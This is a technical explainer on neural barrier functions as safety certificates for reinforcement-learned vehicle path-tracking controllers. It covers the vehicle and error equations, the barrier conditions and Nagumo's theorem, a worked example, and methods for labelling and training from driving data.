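# Neural barrier functions as safety certificates for learned vehicle controllers

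## Path tracking, learned controllers and barrier functions

In automated driving, path tracking means steering and accelerating a vehicle so that it follows a given path, such as the centre line of a lane. A learned controller is a neural network that takes the vehicle's state (distance from the path, heading, speed) and returns a steering angle and an acceleration. Reinforcement learning trains this network over many simulated drives, adjusting it to collect more reward for progress and lose less for deviations. A neural barrier function is a second network, trained after the controller is finished, that assigns a number to each state of the vehicle. If that number can never change from positive to negative while the controller drives, a vehicle that starts in a safe state remains in safe states.

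Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained such functions for controllers in three simulations of increasing realism, the last in the open-source racing simulator TORCS. Qin's thesis, *Learning Safety Certificates for Neural Controllers*, covers the same method. They were interested in learned controllers because of the limits of older ones. The Stanley controller, a steering rule named after the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, has good stability properties at low speed on tires that do not slip, but its performance degrades outside those conditions. Model-predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem many times a second, copes with harder driving but needs a precise model of the vehicle. A neural network can learn to handle speed and slip from experience, but it comes with no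 guarantees.

### Two errors and the equations behind them

Two quantities describe how well a vehicle tracks its path. The distance error d is the distance from the vehicle to the nearest point of the path, with a plus sign when the vehicle is to the left. The angle error θ is the vehicle's heading minus the direction of the path at that nearest point, so that a positive θ means the vehicle points to the left of where the path goes. (Qin and colleagues use θ for the heading itself; here the heading is ψ.)

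The simplest model in use is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls where it points. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the equations are

x' = v cos ψ,  y' = v sin ψ,  ψ' = (v/L) tan δ,  v' = a

where x and y give the position of the rear axle, v is the speed and L the wheelbase. The controller supplies the steering angle δ and the acceleration a.

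These equations describe motion over the ground, whereas the controller's task concerns motion relative to the path. To get from one to the other, split the vehicle's velocity into a part along the path, v cos θ, and a part across it, v sin θ. The part across is the rate at which d changes. The part along moves the nearest point forward, though at a different speed from the vehicle's own, because a vehicle on the inside of a bend covers less ground than the centre line beside it. Let κ be the curvature of the path, the angle in radians by which its direction turns per metre (1/20 for a left-hand bend of radius 20 m). The nearest point then advances at v cos θ / (1 − κd), the path direction turns at κ times that speed, and the errors obey

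d' = v sin θ

θ' = (v/L) tan δ − κ v cos θ / (1 − κd)

as long as κd is less than 1, which is to say as long as the vehicle has not reached the centre of the bend.

The curvature is an external input set by the road, not by d, θ or v. The closed loop, meaning the vehicle and its controller together, is therefore a self-contained system only once the curvature is specified. Otherwise, a safety claim must hold for every curvature in a stated range. A claim without a stated range applies only to straight roads or to one particular track.

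At higher speeds the assumption that wheels roll where they point breaks down, and tires slip sideways. The dynamic model adds two components to the state, the lateral speed v_y and the yaw rate r (how fast the vehicle spins about its vertical axis), and renames the forward speed v_x:

v_x' = a − (1/m) F_f sin δ + v_y r

v_y' = (1/m)(F_f cos δ + F_r) − v_x r

r' = (1/I_z)(l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r)

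Here m is the mass, I_z is the yaw inertia (the resistance to being spun), and l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. F_f and F_r are the sideways tire forces. In the usual linear approximation, each is proportional to a slip angle, the angle between where the tire points and where it travels, so F_f = −c_f α_f and F_r = −c_r α_r, with α_f = arctan((v_y + l_f r)/v_x) − δ and α_r = arctan((v_y − l_r r)/v_x). The yaw equation printed in Qin and colleagues' paper has 1/L where it should have 1/I_z. This is a misprint, because a torque divided by a length is a force, whereas r' is an angular acceleration.

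With slip, the error equations become d' = v_x sin θ + v_y cos θ and θ' = r − κ(v_x cos θ − v_y sin θ)/(1 − κd). A vehicle that points straight along its path can now drift off it, because d' equals v_y instead of zero when θ = 0. The state grows from three components (d, θ and speed) to five, so a function of only d and θ lacks information that affects the motion.

### What test drives leave open

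A test drive follows one trajectory from one starting state for a limited time. If 1,000 drives from randomly drawn starting states all stay on the path, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%, and it holds only for drives of the same length with starting states drawn the same way. The safety claim at issue is that no trajectory starting anywhere in a continuum of safe states ever leaves that set.

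Trajectories that start close together stay close for a while, so a safe drive also gives evidence about a small neighbourhood of starting states, but this neighbourhood can shrink quickly as the drive gets longer. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop (the largest ratio of the difference between two states' rates of change to the difference between the states), then two trajectories can separate by a factor of up to e^(Kt) after t seconds. For K = 2 per second and a ten-second drive, that factor is close to 500 million. This is a worst case, and a good controller draws trajectories together, but one would have to prove that it does so everywhere.

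The property to prove is forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. If such a set contains the vehicle's starting state and no state in which the vehicle is off the road, the vehicle never goes off the road. This argument doesn't require computing any trajectories.

A forward invariant set is usually smaller than the set of acceptable states. For example, a vehicle may be required to stay within 0.5 m of the path. The strip of all states with |d| ≤ 0.5 is not forward invariant, because a vehicle at d = 0.49 that points sharply outwards will leave it a moment later. An invariant set within the strip must exclude such states, even though they still meet the requirement.

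### The barrier conditions

A barrier function describes the set through a single number. Write X_s for the safe states and X_u for the unsafe ones, which together make up the whole state space, and B for a function of the state. Its Lie derivative is the rate at which B changes as the closed loop moves. By the chain rule this is the sum, over the components of the state, of the slope of B in that component times the rate of change of that component:

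L_f B(x) = Σ (∂B/∂x_i) · f_i(x, g(x))

where f holds the vehicle's equations and g is the controller. In the definition that Qin and colleagues use, B is a barrier function if

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every safe state,
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state,
3. L_f B(x) > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

The states with B = 0 form the safety boundary. Much of the literature reverses the signs, so that B is negative or zero where the system is safe.

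Only the third condition involves motion, and it applies only on the boundary, where B = 0. This is enough to keep B from becoming negative. Suppose a trajectory starts with B ≥ 0 and later has B < 0. Because B changes continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment before that later time at which B = 0. The third condition gives B a positive rate of change at this moment, so B must be positive immediately afterwards. But B would have to be negative after its last zero, so no such trajectory exists.

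Mitio Nagumo proved this result in a 1942 German paper, with the opposite sign and for functions that need not be differentiable. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Control engineers usually use the name "Nagumo's theorem" for a sharper statement, which *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) states geometrically: a closed set is forward invariant if and only if the velocity at each boundary point is directed into the set or along its boundary. In terms of B, this condition is L_f B ≥ 0 on the boundary.

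The condition L_f B ≥ 0 on the boundary may not guarantee safety when L_f B = 0. For example, if a point moves along a line with x' = −1 and B = x³, the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. At the boundary, x = 0, the slope of B is 3x² = 0, so L_f B = 0 and the condition holds, but the point still crosses into the unsafe states. Because the slope of B is zero there, L_f B would be zero whichever way the point moved.

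There are two ways to rule this out. One is to require the strict inequality L_f B > 0, which cannot hold where the gradient of B (the list of its slopes) is zero. Qin and colleagues do this, as did the earlier *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). The other is to allow equality and separately require the gradient to be non-zero on the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states Nagumo's theorem in this form.

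The second way also needs the closed loop to be Lipschitz, so that each starting state has only one trajectory. Otherwise, a trajectory can leave the safe set even if the barrier condition holds on its boundary. For example, x' = −2√|x| has zero velocity at x = 0, so B = x satisfies L_f B ≥ 0 there with a gradient of 1. One solution starting at zero stays there, but another, x = −t², leaves the safe set x ≥ 0. Networks with the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and Qin and colleagues assume that the vehicle dynamics are too.

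The application of these ideas to safety verification owes most to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their setting is slightly different because they specify only the initial and unsafe states, so the zero level of B may lie anywhere in the gap between the two sets. They also allow for disturbances, such as road curvature, by requiring the derivative condition for every value a disturbance can take. However, their first theorem has the non-strict inequality on B = 0 and no condition on the gradient, so, read literally, it allows the cubic as a barrier certificate. If the point starts at x = 1, the states x ≤ −1 are unsafe, and B = −x³ to match their signs, all the conditions hold, but the point is in the unsafe set two seconds later. A second version in the same paper imposes the inequality at all states and is sound.

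### A worked example

A vehicle that moves at a constant 1 m/s along a straight path is simple enough to check by hand. Let the controller steer so that

d' = sin θ,  θ' = −d − 2θ

with d in metres and θ in radians. The first equation is the kinematic model with v = 1 and κ = 0. The second is the effect of the controller, which turns the vehicle back in proportion to its distance from the path and damps the turn in proportion to its angle. In steering terms tan δ = −L(d + 2θ). For a small test vehicle with a wheelbase of 0.3 m, the steering angle stays below about 24 degrees at all the states that matter below. This two-term rule stands in for a neural network, and nothing in the barrier conditions would change if a network took its place. Only the algebra would.

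As the barrier function take

B = 0.5 − (3d² + 2dθ + θ²)

The safe set, where B ≥ 0, is a tilted ellipse in the plane of d and θ. The bracket equals 2d² + (d + θ)². If this is at most 0.5, then d² is at most 0.25, so every state in the ellipse lies within 0.5 m of the path. Completing the square the other way gives θ² ≤ 0.75, so the angle is at most 0.87 radians, about 50 degrees.

Now the Lie derivative. The slope of B in d is −(6d + 2θ), and in θ it is −(2d + 2θ). Each slope times its rate of change gives

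B' = −(6d + 2θ) sin θ + (2d + 2θ)(d + 2θ)

If sin θ were equal to θ, this would come to 2(d² + θ²). Keeping track of the difference gives the exact expression

B' = 2(d² + θ²) + (6d + 2θ)(θ − sin θ)

The first term is positive everywhere except at d = θ = 0. The second can be negative, but it is small. The gap between θ and sin θ is never more than |θ|³/6, and inside the ellipse |6d + 2θ| is at most 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.87, or about 4.7. The second term is therefore at most 0.8|θ|³ in size, which for |θ| ≤ 0.87 is less than 0.7θ². What remains is

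B' ≥ 2d² + 1.3θ²

The variables d and θ cannot both be zero on the boundary, so B' > 0 there and the third condition holds. The smallest value of B' on the boundary is about 0.29 per second, near d = 0.35 and θ = 0.15 and at the mirror image of that point. A vehicle that starts in the ellipse therefore stays in it, within 0.5 m of the path.

The certificate doesn't cover states outside the ellipse, some of which are harmless. From d = 0.45 and θ = 0.1, where B is −0.21, the vehicle swings out to about 0.46 m and comes back without leaving the strip. From d = 0.49 and θ = 0.5, it leaves the strip and gets nearly 0.6 m from the path before it returns. B classifies both states as unsafe. A function with a different shape might include the first state in its safe set, and one measure of a barrier function's quality is how many harmless states it excludes.

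### A condition on every state

To check the third condition one has to know where B = 0. For an ellipse that is easy, but for a neural network the zero level is an irregular surface with no formula. A common substitute is an inequality at all states,

L_f B(x) ≥ −γB(x)

with γ a positive constant. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the old condition returns, with equality allowed. In the interior B may fall, at a rate proportional to the margin that is left. The inequality implies that B at time t is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, so a B that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

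This argument compares B with the solution of a simpler equation and does not use the gradient. Requiring the inequality to hold in a region around the safe set rules out the cubic counterexample, because x³ with x' = −1 violates the inequality just inside the set's boundary. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) lists the comparison principle alongside Nagumo's theorem as a separate way to prove invariance that works for both open and closed sets.

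B is negative outside the safe set, and the inequality forces it to rise there. This makes the safe set attracting as well as invariant, so if sensor noise or a modelling error pushes the vehicle slightly out, the controller brings it back. The boundary condition alone does not guarantee this.

The worked example shows why it is useful to let B decrease inside the ellipse. On the straight path B never decreases there, so any γ works. If the same vehicle, with the same controller, follows a steady left-hand bend of radius 5 m (κ = 0.2), the angle equation gains the term −κ cos θ/(1 − κd), and B' gains 2(d + θ) times κ cos θ/(1 − κd). At d = −0.1 and θ = −0.1, where the vehicle is a little to the right of the path and pointing outwards, B is 0.44 and falls at about 0.04 per second. A rule that B must never decrease would reject the function, though the vehicle is in no danger. With γ = 0.1,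 B may fall at up to 0.044 per second at that state, so the inequality holds. B' is still positive everywhere on the boundary, so the 0.5 m guarantee still holds on this bend. If the bend tightens to a radius of about 3.1 m, B' reaches zero at a boundary point and the proof fails.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that if the safe set is bounded and L_f B is strictly positive on its boundary, some γ makes the inequality true throughout the interior. They also constructed an unbounded safe set for which every γ fails, but that case does not arise in path tracking because d, θ and speed are limited.

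Their 2017 journal paper, which builds on a 2014 conference paper by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, allows any increasing function of B that vanishes at zero in place of γB. The linear form appears earlier, in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) and in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) by Dai, Gan and colleagues, who wanted a condition loose enough to admit more functions but still convenient for numerical search. Qin and colleagues chose the linear form for a related reason, which is that an inequality at every state converts directly into a penalty that training can reduce.

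### One controller or some controller

The analysis so far assumes a fixed controller g. Because g appears in the Lie derivative, the conclusion holds only for that controller. Retraining the network, or even slightly updating its weights, changes the closed loop and invalidates the proof until the conditions are checked again.

A control barrier function leaves the choice of control open and requires only that, at each state, some allowed control u satisfy the inequality. That is, the largest value of B' over all allowed u must be at least −γB. Ames and his co-authors developed this form as a design tool. While the vehicle drives, a small optimisation replaces each command the controller proposes with the nearest one that meets the inequality.

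In the example, let the turning rate θ' = u be free. Then B' = −(6d + 2θ) sin θ − 2(d + θ)u. Unless d + θ = 0, a suitable u makes B' as large as desired. Where d + θ = 0, u has no effect and B' = 4d sin d, which is never negative in the ellipse. So B is a control barrier function on the safe set, provided the vehicle can turn fast enough. But a controller that always sets u = 0, starting well inside the ellipse at d = 0 and θ = 0.1, drives straight and is half a metre off the path after five seconds. B is still a valid control barrier function, because it only guarantees that a safe turning rate exists at each point in the safe set, whether or not the controller uses it.

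Conversely, if B satisfies the γ inequality for one fixed controller whose commands are all allowed, then B is a control barrier function for the vehicle, because those commands are the required choices. The same distinction matters when interpreting a comparison by Qin and colleagues, in which vehicles left the learned barrier's safe set under the Stanley controller and under model-predictive control but stayed in it under the neural controller. The barrier applied to the neural controller, so the set was never shown to be invariant under the other two. A vehicle that leaves the set under either of them may still be following the path well, through different states.

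### Why a neural network for B

The example used a quadratic because it was known in advance to work. Near the path the closed loop is almost linear, and linear systems have quadratic certificates that can be found with standard algebra. There is no standard method outside that case. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), describes designing certificates by hand as a matter of intuition and luck, in which the engineer has to guess both the form of the function and its coefficients.

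Sum-of-squares methods automate part of this. The engineer fixes the degree of a polynomial B and leaves its coefficients open. Each barrier condition then requires some polynomial to be non-negative on a region. A polynomial is non-negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, as 3d² + 2dθ + θ² = 2d² + (d + θ)² is. Finding such a decomposition is a convex optimisation problem, a semidefinite program, that computers solve reliably when it is small. Prajna and Jadbabaie built their method on it. For a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state components, but it grows steeply with the degree. For the five components of the dynamic vehicle model, the matrix in the semidefinite program has 21 rows for polynomials of degree 4 and 462 for degree 12.

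A greater obstacle is that the equations must also be polynomial, but a vehicle's equations contain sines, arctangents and a quotient. Prajna and Jadbabaie suggest either introducing new variables or replacing the system with a polynomial one that covers all its behaviour. The bound of |θ|³/6 in the worked example is a small instance of the second method. Neither method is attractive for a neural controller. The controller in Qin and colleagues' experiments has two layers of 128 units, so adding one variable per unit to the five state components would give 261 variables. The matrix for degree 4 would then have more than 34,000 rows, unless some special structure can be exploited. For TORCS, the engineer has no equations to put in.

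Dai and colleagues also point out that failing to find a polynomial certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. A valid certificate may have a higher degree, or may not be polynomial. On unbounded domains, the search can miss even trivial certificates. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives a one-dimensional system for which B = −x is a valid certificate but does not satisfy the sum-of-squares constraints.

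With a neural network, the designer doesn't have to guess the form of the barrier function. A network with enough units can approximate a boundary of almost any shape, and its gradient is available at every state. Training needs only sampled states and the motion observed from them. The rates of change in the Lie derivative can come from a simulator or a formula. However, Qin and colleagues found that strongly non-convex safe regions were hard for the network to learn.

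A successful sum-of-squares program returns a function that meets the barrier conditions at every state in the region, up to numerical error. Training a neural network returns a function that meets them at most of the sampled states, so a separate check has to establish whether they also hold between the samples. Qin and colleagues never got this check to succeed on the whole boundary for their neural controllers, so they call their functions almost-barrier functions, meaning that the conditions may fail on a small share of the boundary.

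## Identifying safe and unsafe states from driving data

The first two barrier conditions refer to safe and unsafe states, so the states must be labeled before training can start. A vehicle inside its lane may still be in an unsafe state. The lane, like the 0.5 m strip described earlier, is not forward invariant, and at high speed even the best steering may come too late to keep the vehicle inside. At 30 m/s, with tires that can supply a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the tightest turn has a radius R of about 112 m. A vehicle that points outwards by an angle θ on a straight road moves a further R(1 − cos θ) outwards before it runs parallel to the lane again. For θ = 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, this is 0.56 m. If the vehicle is only 0.4 m from the lane edge when it starts to turn back, it will cross the edge under any controller that holds its speed.

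If the lane edge separates safe states from unsafe ones, no barrier function exists, because it would prove the lane forward invariant, and a vehicle cannot be kept in the lane from every state inside it. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens when a network trains on a badly chosen safe set. If the set is too large, the network cannot satisfy all the conditions at once, and its boundary ends up around states where the Lie derivative has the wrong sign. If the set is too small, a valid function exists but certifies fewer states than it could. Reachability analysis, which uses a grid to compute which states can be kept safe, would give the largest valid set. But its output is already a barrier function, so the network would have nothing left to learn, and the grid becomes impractical beyond about five state components.

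### Labels from the controller's own drives

Qin and colleagues used the controller's behaviour to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained the controller with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future reward and gives a bonus for varied actions. Once the vehicle could finish laps without leaving the path, they started it from random positions around the path centre and labelled every state it visited as safe.

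The unsafe states come from a sampling procedure that needs no further driving:

1. Draw M candidate states uniformly at random from the state space.
2. For each candidate, find the k nearest neighbours among the visited states, the states already labelled unsafe and the other candidates.
3. If most of these neighbours are visited states, discard the candidate.
4. Label the remaining candidates unsafe, and repeat with new ones until there are enough.

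Discarded candidates get no label, so every safe label belongs to a state the vehicle reached. Qin and colleagues need only enough samples to show the shape of the boundary and the region around it, so they do not try to cover the whole state space.

Visited states are a good starting point because, if every drive from every starting state in some region were recorded forever, they would form a forward invariant set. Any state that followed a visited state would also be a visited state. Real recordings give only a finite number of points from this set, and the neighbour vote is a guess about the space between them.

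The vehicle from the worked example illustrates the vote. Here k = 5, d is in metres, θ is in radians, and the lane ends at |d| = 0.5. A three-second drive from d = 0.30 and θ = 0, recorded every half second, gives seven visited states: (0.30, 0), (0.27, −0.09), (0.22, −0.11), (0.17, −0.10), (0.12, −0.08), (0.09, −0.06) and (0.06, −0.04). Suppose the first draw produces the six candidates below. The last column gives the largest |d| the vehicle would reach from each candidate.

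| Candidate (d, θ) | Visited states among the 5 nearest | Outcome | Largest \|d\| from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, −0.05) | 5 | discarded | 0.20 m |
| (0.35, 0.20) | 2 | unsafe | 0.38 m |
| (0.40, 0.25) | 1 | unsafe | 0.44 m |
| (0.45, 0.10) | 2 | unsafe | 0.46 m |
| (0.50, 0.15) | 2 | unsafe | 0.52 m |
| (0.49, 0.50) | 1 | unsafe | 0.59 m |

The five nearest neighbours of the candidate state (0.45, 0.10) are three other candidates, at distances of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.16, and two visited states, (0.30, 0) and (0.27, −0.09), at distances of 0.18 and 0.26. Most of the neighbours are candidates, so (0.45, 0.10) is labelled unsafe.

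### Unvisited states and dangerous states

Three of the five states labeled unsafe in the table never lead the vehicle out of its lane. They are labeled unsafe only because no recorded drive came near them. More drives starting from larger errors would correct some of these labels, but the procedure cannot distinguish a state the controller cannot handle from one it never encountered.

The labels also depend on two choices unrelated to the vehicle, the value of k and the scaling of the state components. With k = 7, once the first candidate has been removed, the vote on (0.45, 0.10) includes two more visited states and goes four to three for discarding it. With k = 5 but d in centimetres, differences in angle barely affect which states are nearest. The five nearest neighbours of (0.35, 0.20) are then three visited states and two candidates, so it loses its unsafe label. The dynamic model's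 state combines distances, angles, speeds and a yaw rate, so it needs a rule for how many metres count as one radian, and likewise for the other units. A common choice is to divide each component by its range.

Sampling density also affects where the line between safe and unsafe states falls. In the first round there are no unsafe states yet, so the vote in effect compares the local densities of visited states and candidates. The line falls roughly where the two are equal, and a larger M moves it inwards. Later rounds can move it further, because unsafe states accumulate along the edge and outvote the visited states just inside it. A good controller makes this worse because it brings the vehicle back to the path quickly and keeps it there, which leaves the data thinnest at large errors, where the line has to be drawn. Random starting positions only partly make up for this.

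This method can also label unsafe states as safe. A visited state keeps its safe label whatever the vehicle does next, so if a drive goes off the path, or the recording stops just before it would have, the states leading up to that moment are mislabelled. Qin and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller is already close to safe. Even so, for the dynamic model, the first function trained on such labels violated the conditions on more than half of its boundary, and improving it took many rounds of relabelling counterexamples.

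Wrong labels can't invalidate a completed proof of forward invariance, because the proof depends on condition 3, not on the labels. But with labels of this kind, invariance means only that the vehicle stays among states resembling those it has visited. Showing that it stays in its lane also requires checking that every state with B ≥ 0 lies inside the lane.

### Regions declared in advance

An engineer can base the labels on the lane by declaring |d| > 0.5 unsafe and a small region around the path safe, and leaving the states in between unlabelled. "Unsafe" then means that the vehicle has broken the lane rule, and labelling requires no driving. Tuncali and co-authors declared regions in advance this way. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) used a similar scheme for a point that must avoid a round obstacle. They labelled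 states inside the obstacle unsafe and states beyond a fixed margin safe, and left the band between them out of the training data.

The difficulty is in declaring the safe region, because all of it has to lie inside some invariant set. According to So and colleagues, several earlier papers assume a suitable region without explaining how to find it. They also show how a sensible-looking rule can fail for a vehicle moving straight towards an edge at distance p, with braking limited to 1 m/s². The rule allows an approach speed of at most αp, so the vehicle has to slow down as it gets closer. With α = 1, it allows 4 m/s at a distance of 4 m, but stopping from that speed takes 8 m. Every positive α fails at some distance. Only α = 0 is valid, and that forbids any movement towards the edge.

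### Labels from rollouts

To find out whether a state is dangerous under a given controller, one can start the simulator there and watch. So and colleagues turned this into a barrier function. Let h be a measure of violation that is positive when the vehicle breaks the rule, such as h = |d| − 0.5. The value of a state is the worst violation at any time from then on:

V(x₀) = sup h(x_t) over all t ≥ 0

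In the table, V is the last column minus 0.5. The state (0.45, 0.10) is safe because V is −0.04 there, while (0.49, 0.50) is unsafe because V is 0.09. V never rises as the vehicle drives, because the future of a later state is part of the future of an earlier one, so the states with V ≤ 0 form a forward invariant set. This is the largest invariant set within the lane for this controller, because it contains every state from which the controller keeps the vehicle in the lane. With the signs used here, −V is the barrier function, although its rate of change can be zero on the boundary, where Qin and colleagues require it to be positive.

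Labeling a state with a rollout gives the label its intended meaning but takes more computation. At 20 steps per second, a ten-second rollout takes 200 simulator steps. The rollout also labels every state it passes through, since it records the worst violation after each one, but the labels for the last few states are based on very little subsequent driving. The simulator also has to accept any starting state, which TORCS does not. Each label holds only for the simulated road, and the same starting state may have a positive V on a road with a tighter bend.

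Because rollouts are finite, So and colleagues use a recursive equation, in which V at the starting state equals the larger of the worst violation in the first T seconds and V at the state reached after T seconds. They train a network to satisfy this equation on recorded rollouts, but a large enough constant also satisfies it at every state. To avoid that solution, they discount later violations and gradually reduce the discount to zero during training. The discounted function does not meet the barrier condition, and even the final network gives no guarantee until it is verified.

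So et al. developed control barrier functions to correct other controllers while they run. In simulations of a Segway and of an F-16 with 16 state variables, their functions kept the system safe from a much larger region of starting states than neural barriers trained on a declared safe set around the resting state. One limitation they name is that the method needs an accurate dynamics model, since a rollout in a wrong model can label a dangerous state safe.

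### Labels from demonstrations and recorded data

Recorded driving is often easier to get than a simulator that can start from any state. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed learning barriers from the safe trajectories of an expert, such as a human driver avoiding obstacles. The result is a control barrier function, because a skilled driver's recovery shows only that some control input keeps the vehicle safe. Certifying one learned controller requires demonstrations from that controller's own drives, which is in effect what Qin and colleagues recorded.

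In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) replace the neighbour vote with an explicit construction. They put a ball of fixed radius around every demonstrated state, small enough that every state in the ball satisfies the rules. The barrier may be positive only in the union of these balls. A thin layer around this region counts as unsafe, and its samples can come from a grid because they require no driving data.

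This shows how many samples are enough. Suppose the function is at most −0.1 at every sampled state in the layer, and its slope never exceeds 2. If every state in the layer is less than 0.05 from a sample, the function is negative throughout the layer. The function also needs a distance of at least 0.1 to rise from −0.1 to 0.1, so it cannot be required to reach 0.1 at demonstrated states closer to the layer than that. Lindemann and colleagues therefore drop the requirement for those states and accept a smaller safe set. With similar conditions on the Lie derivative, they can prove that the learned function is valid. They tried the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with camera images as input. The method needs a lot of data. A grid with 20 points per component has 400 points for d and θ alone, and 3.2 million for the five components of the dynamic model.

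Most later methods give up this proof to try to label states with less data. As Tabbara and Sibai describe it, the in-distribution barrier method of Castañeda and co-authors first trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. It then tries random actions at each recorded state and, if the network assigns an action low probability, labels the resulting state unsafe. In dense data, that state often lies on another recorded trajectory, so nearly identical states get opposite labels. In Tabbara and Sibai's obstacle test, the point reached its goal in 6% of runs on average with the resulting barriers, compared with 94% for an ordinary neural barrier trained on declared labels.

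Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, compared several ways of labelling states as safe or unsafe with the true labels. One method, from Lindemann and colleagues' line of work, treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, identifying them as states that few others have among their nearest neighbours. For a pendulum, this mislabelled states near the origin, in the middle of the safe region. When a point had to get past an obstacle, the barrier learned from these labels prevented every collision but let the point reach its goal in only 10% of runs, against 86% with true labels. For a car model with constant speed and a limited turning rate, 69% of runs with the method's labels ended in a collision, against 0.3% with true labels.

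Yang and Sibai's own method looks for states that the expert avoided although the task led there. It runs a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety, except for the current estimate of the constraint. A classifier then learns to separate the states this controller reaches from those in the expert's demonstrations, and the two steps repeat. In the ideal case, the classifier rejects the backward reachable set, the states from which no control can prevent a failure. This is close to what "dangerous" should mean, except that it assumes the best possible controller instead of a given one. In practice, the classifier also rejected distant regions that the expert had no reason to visit. The collision rate fell to 1.8% for the car but was still 17% for a quadrotor, compared with 1.5% for the quadrotor with true labels.

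A different remedy is to stop treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai keep the labels for recorded states known to be safe or unsafe, and add a penalty that lowers B at states reached by random actions. Unfamiliar states then tend to score lower than familiar ones without getting a label that might contradict the data. In a navigation task with camera images, adding the penalty to the same network reduced collisions from 14% to 1.3%, though the method gives no formal guarantee. The older practice of treating unfamiliar states as unsafe is still in use. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) labels all expert states as safe and all states the robot visits during training as unsafe, and describes this as a simplifying assumption. The assumption becomes less accurate as training succeeds,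 because a robot that imitates the expert well visits the same states.

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to label the states that come before a failure. When a recorded drive ends in a collision, the method labels only the collision state unsafe. It leaves the nine steps before it, 1.8 seconds in the simulations, unlabelled at first because the vehicle might still have been able to avoid the collision. Later in training, another network proposes the safest control at each of these states. If that control leads to a state where B is positive and which resembles the training data, the method labels the earlier state safe. Otherwise it labels the earlier state unsafe, even if the only reason is that the resulting state is unlike the training data.

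Yu and colleagues tested this on a slow mobile robot among pedestrians, using data from 40 minutes of manual driving, 25 of them from failed runs. The robot succeeded in 93% of 30 runs, compared with 47% for a standard neural barrier. Better labels explain only part of the difference, because the standard barrier also had to satisfy the Lie derivative condition for every control the driver had used, including clumsy ones.

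## Training the barrier network

Once the sampled states have labels, the next task is to find a function that meets the three barrier conditions. Qin and colleagues search among networks with one hidden layer of 256 units:

B(x) = c + Σ w_j tanh(a_j · x + b_j)

The sum runs over the units, and in each unit a_j · x is a weighted sum of the state components. The function tanh is S-shaped and rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the inputs are d and θ, each unit makes a smooth step across a straight line in their plane, and 256 steps of different heights and directions can add up to a function with a curved zero level. Training adjusts 1,025 numbers: two a's, one b and one w for each unit, plus c.

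The slope of B in the state component x_i also has a formula:

∂B/∂x_i = Σ w_j a_ji (1 − tanh²(a_j · x + b_j))

These slopes matter because they enter the Lie derivative. The controller's units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the barrier network used them too, its units' slopes would jump where their inputs cross zero, and B would have no well-defined Lie derivative where the safety boundary meets one of these jumps. The slope of tanh exists everywhere and changes gradually. The bracket in the formula also always lies between 0 and 1, which later helps in bounding the gradient over a whole box of states. However, the bracket is close to zero when a unit's input is large and positive or large and negative. Where this happens to all the units, B is almost flat, and its Lie derivative is close to zero however the vehicle moves.

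### Three penalties

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that reduces a loss, which measures how badly B violates the barrier conditions at the samples. Qin and colleagues use

Loss = w_s · mean over safe samples of max(−B, 0)
 + w_u · mean over unsafe samples of max(B, 0)
 + w_l · mean over safe samples of max(−L_f B − γB, 0)

where w_s, w_u and w_l are positive weights. The first term averages the amounts by which B is below zero at safe states, so a safe state with B = 0.2 adds nothing and one with B = −0.3 adds 0.3. The second term does the reverse for unsafe states. The third applies the inequality L_f B ≥ −γB and adds the amount by which B falls faster than the inequality permits.

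If B equals 1 at every state, the first and third terms are zero, so only the unsafe samples force B below zero. The third term covers only safe samples, which come from recorded drives and so have a known next state. Training therefore does nothing to make B rise outside the safe set, and the inequality loses the attracting property it has when it holds at all states.

A loss of zero is neither necessary nor sufficient for the barrier conditions to hold completely, although Qin and colleagues write that it is both. If B is zero everywhere, the loss is zero, but B is not negative on the unsafe states and does not rise on its boundary. A valid barrier function can also have a positive loss, if it falls faster in the interior than γ permits. Nor does a smaller loss necessarily mean fewer violations. Every term is proportional to B, so dividing B by ten divides the loss by ten without moving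 the boundary or correcting any violations. These problems do not affect the final result, because Qin and colleagues use the loss only as a heuristic for finding candidates and rely on a separate check.

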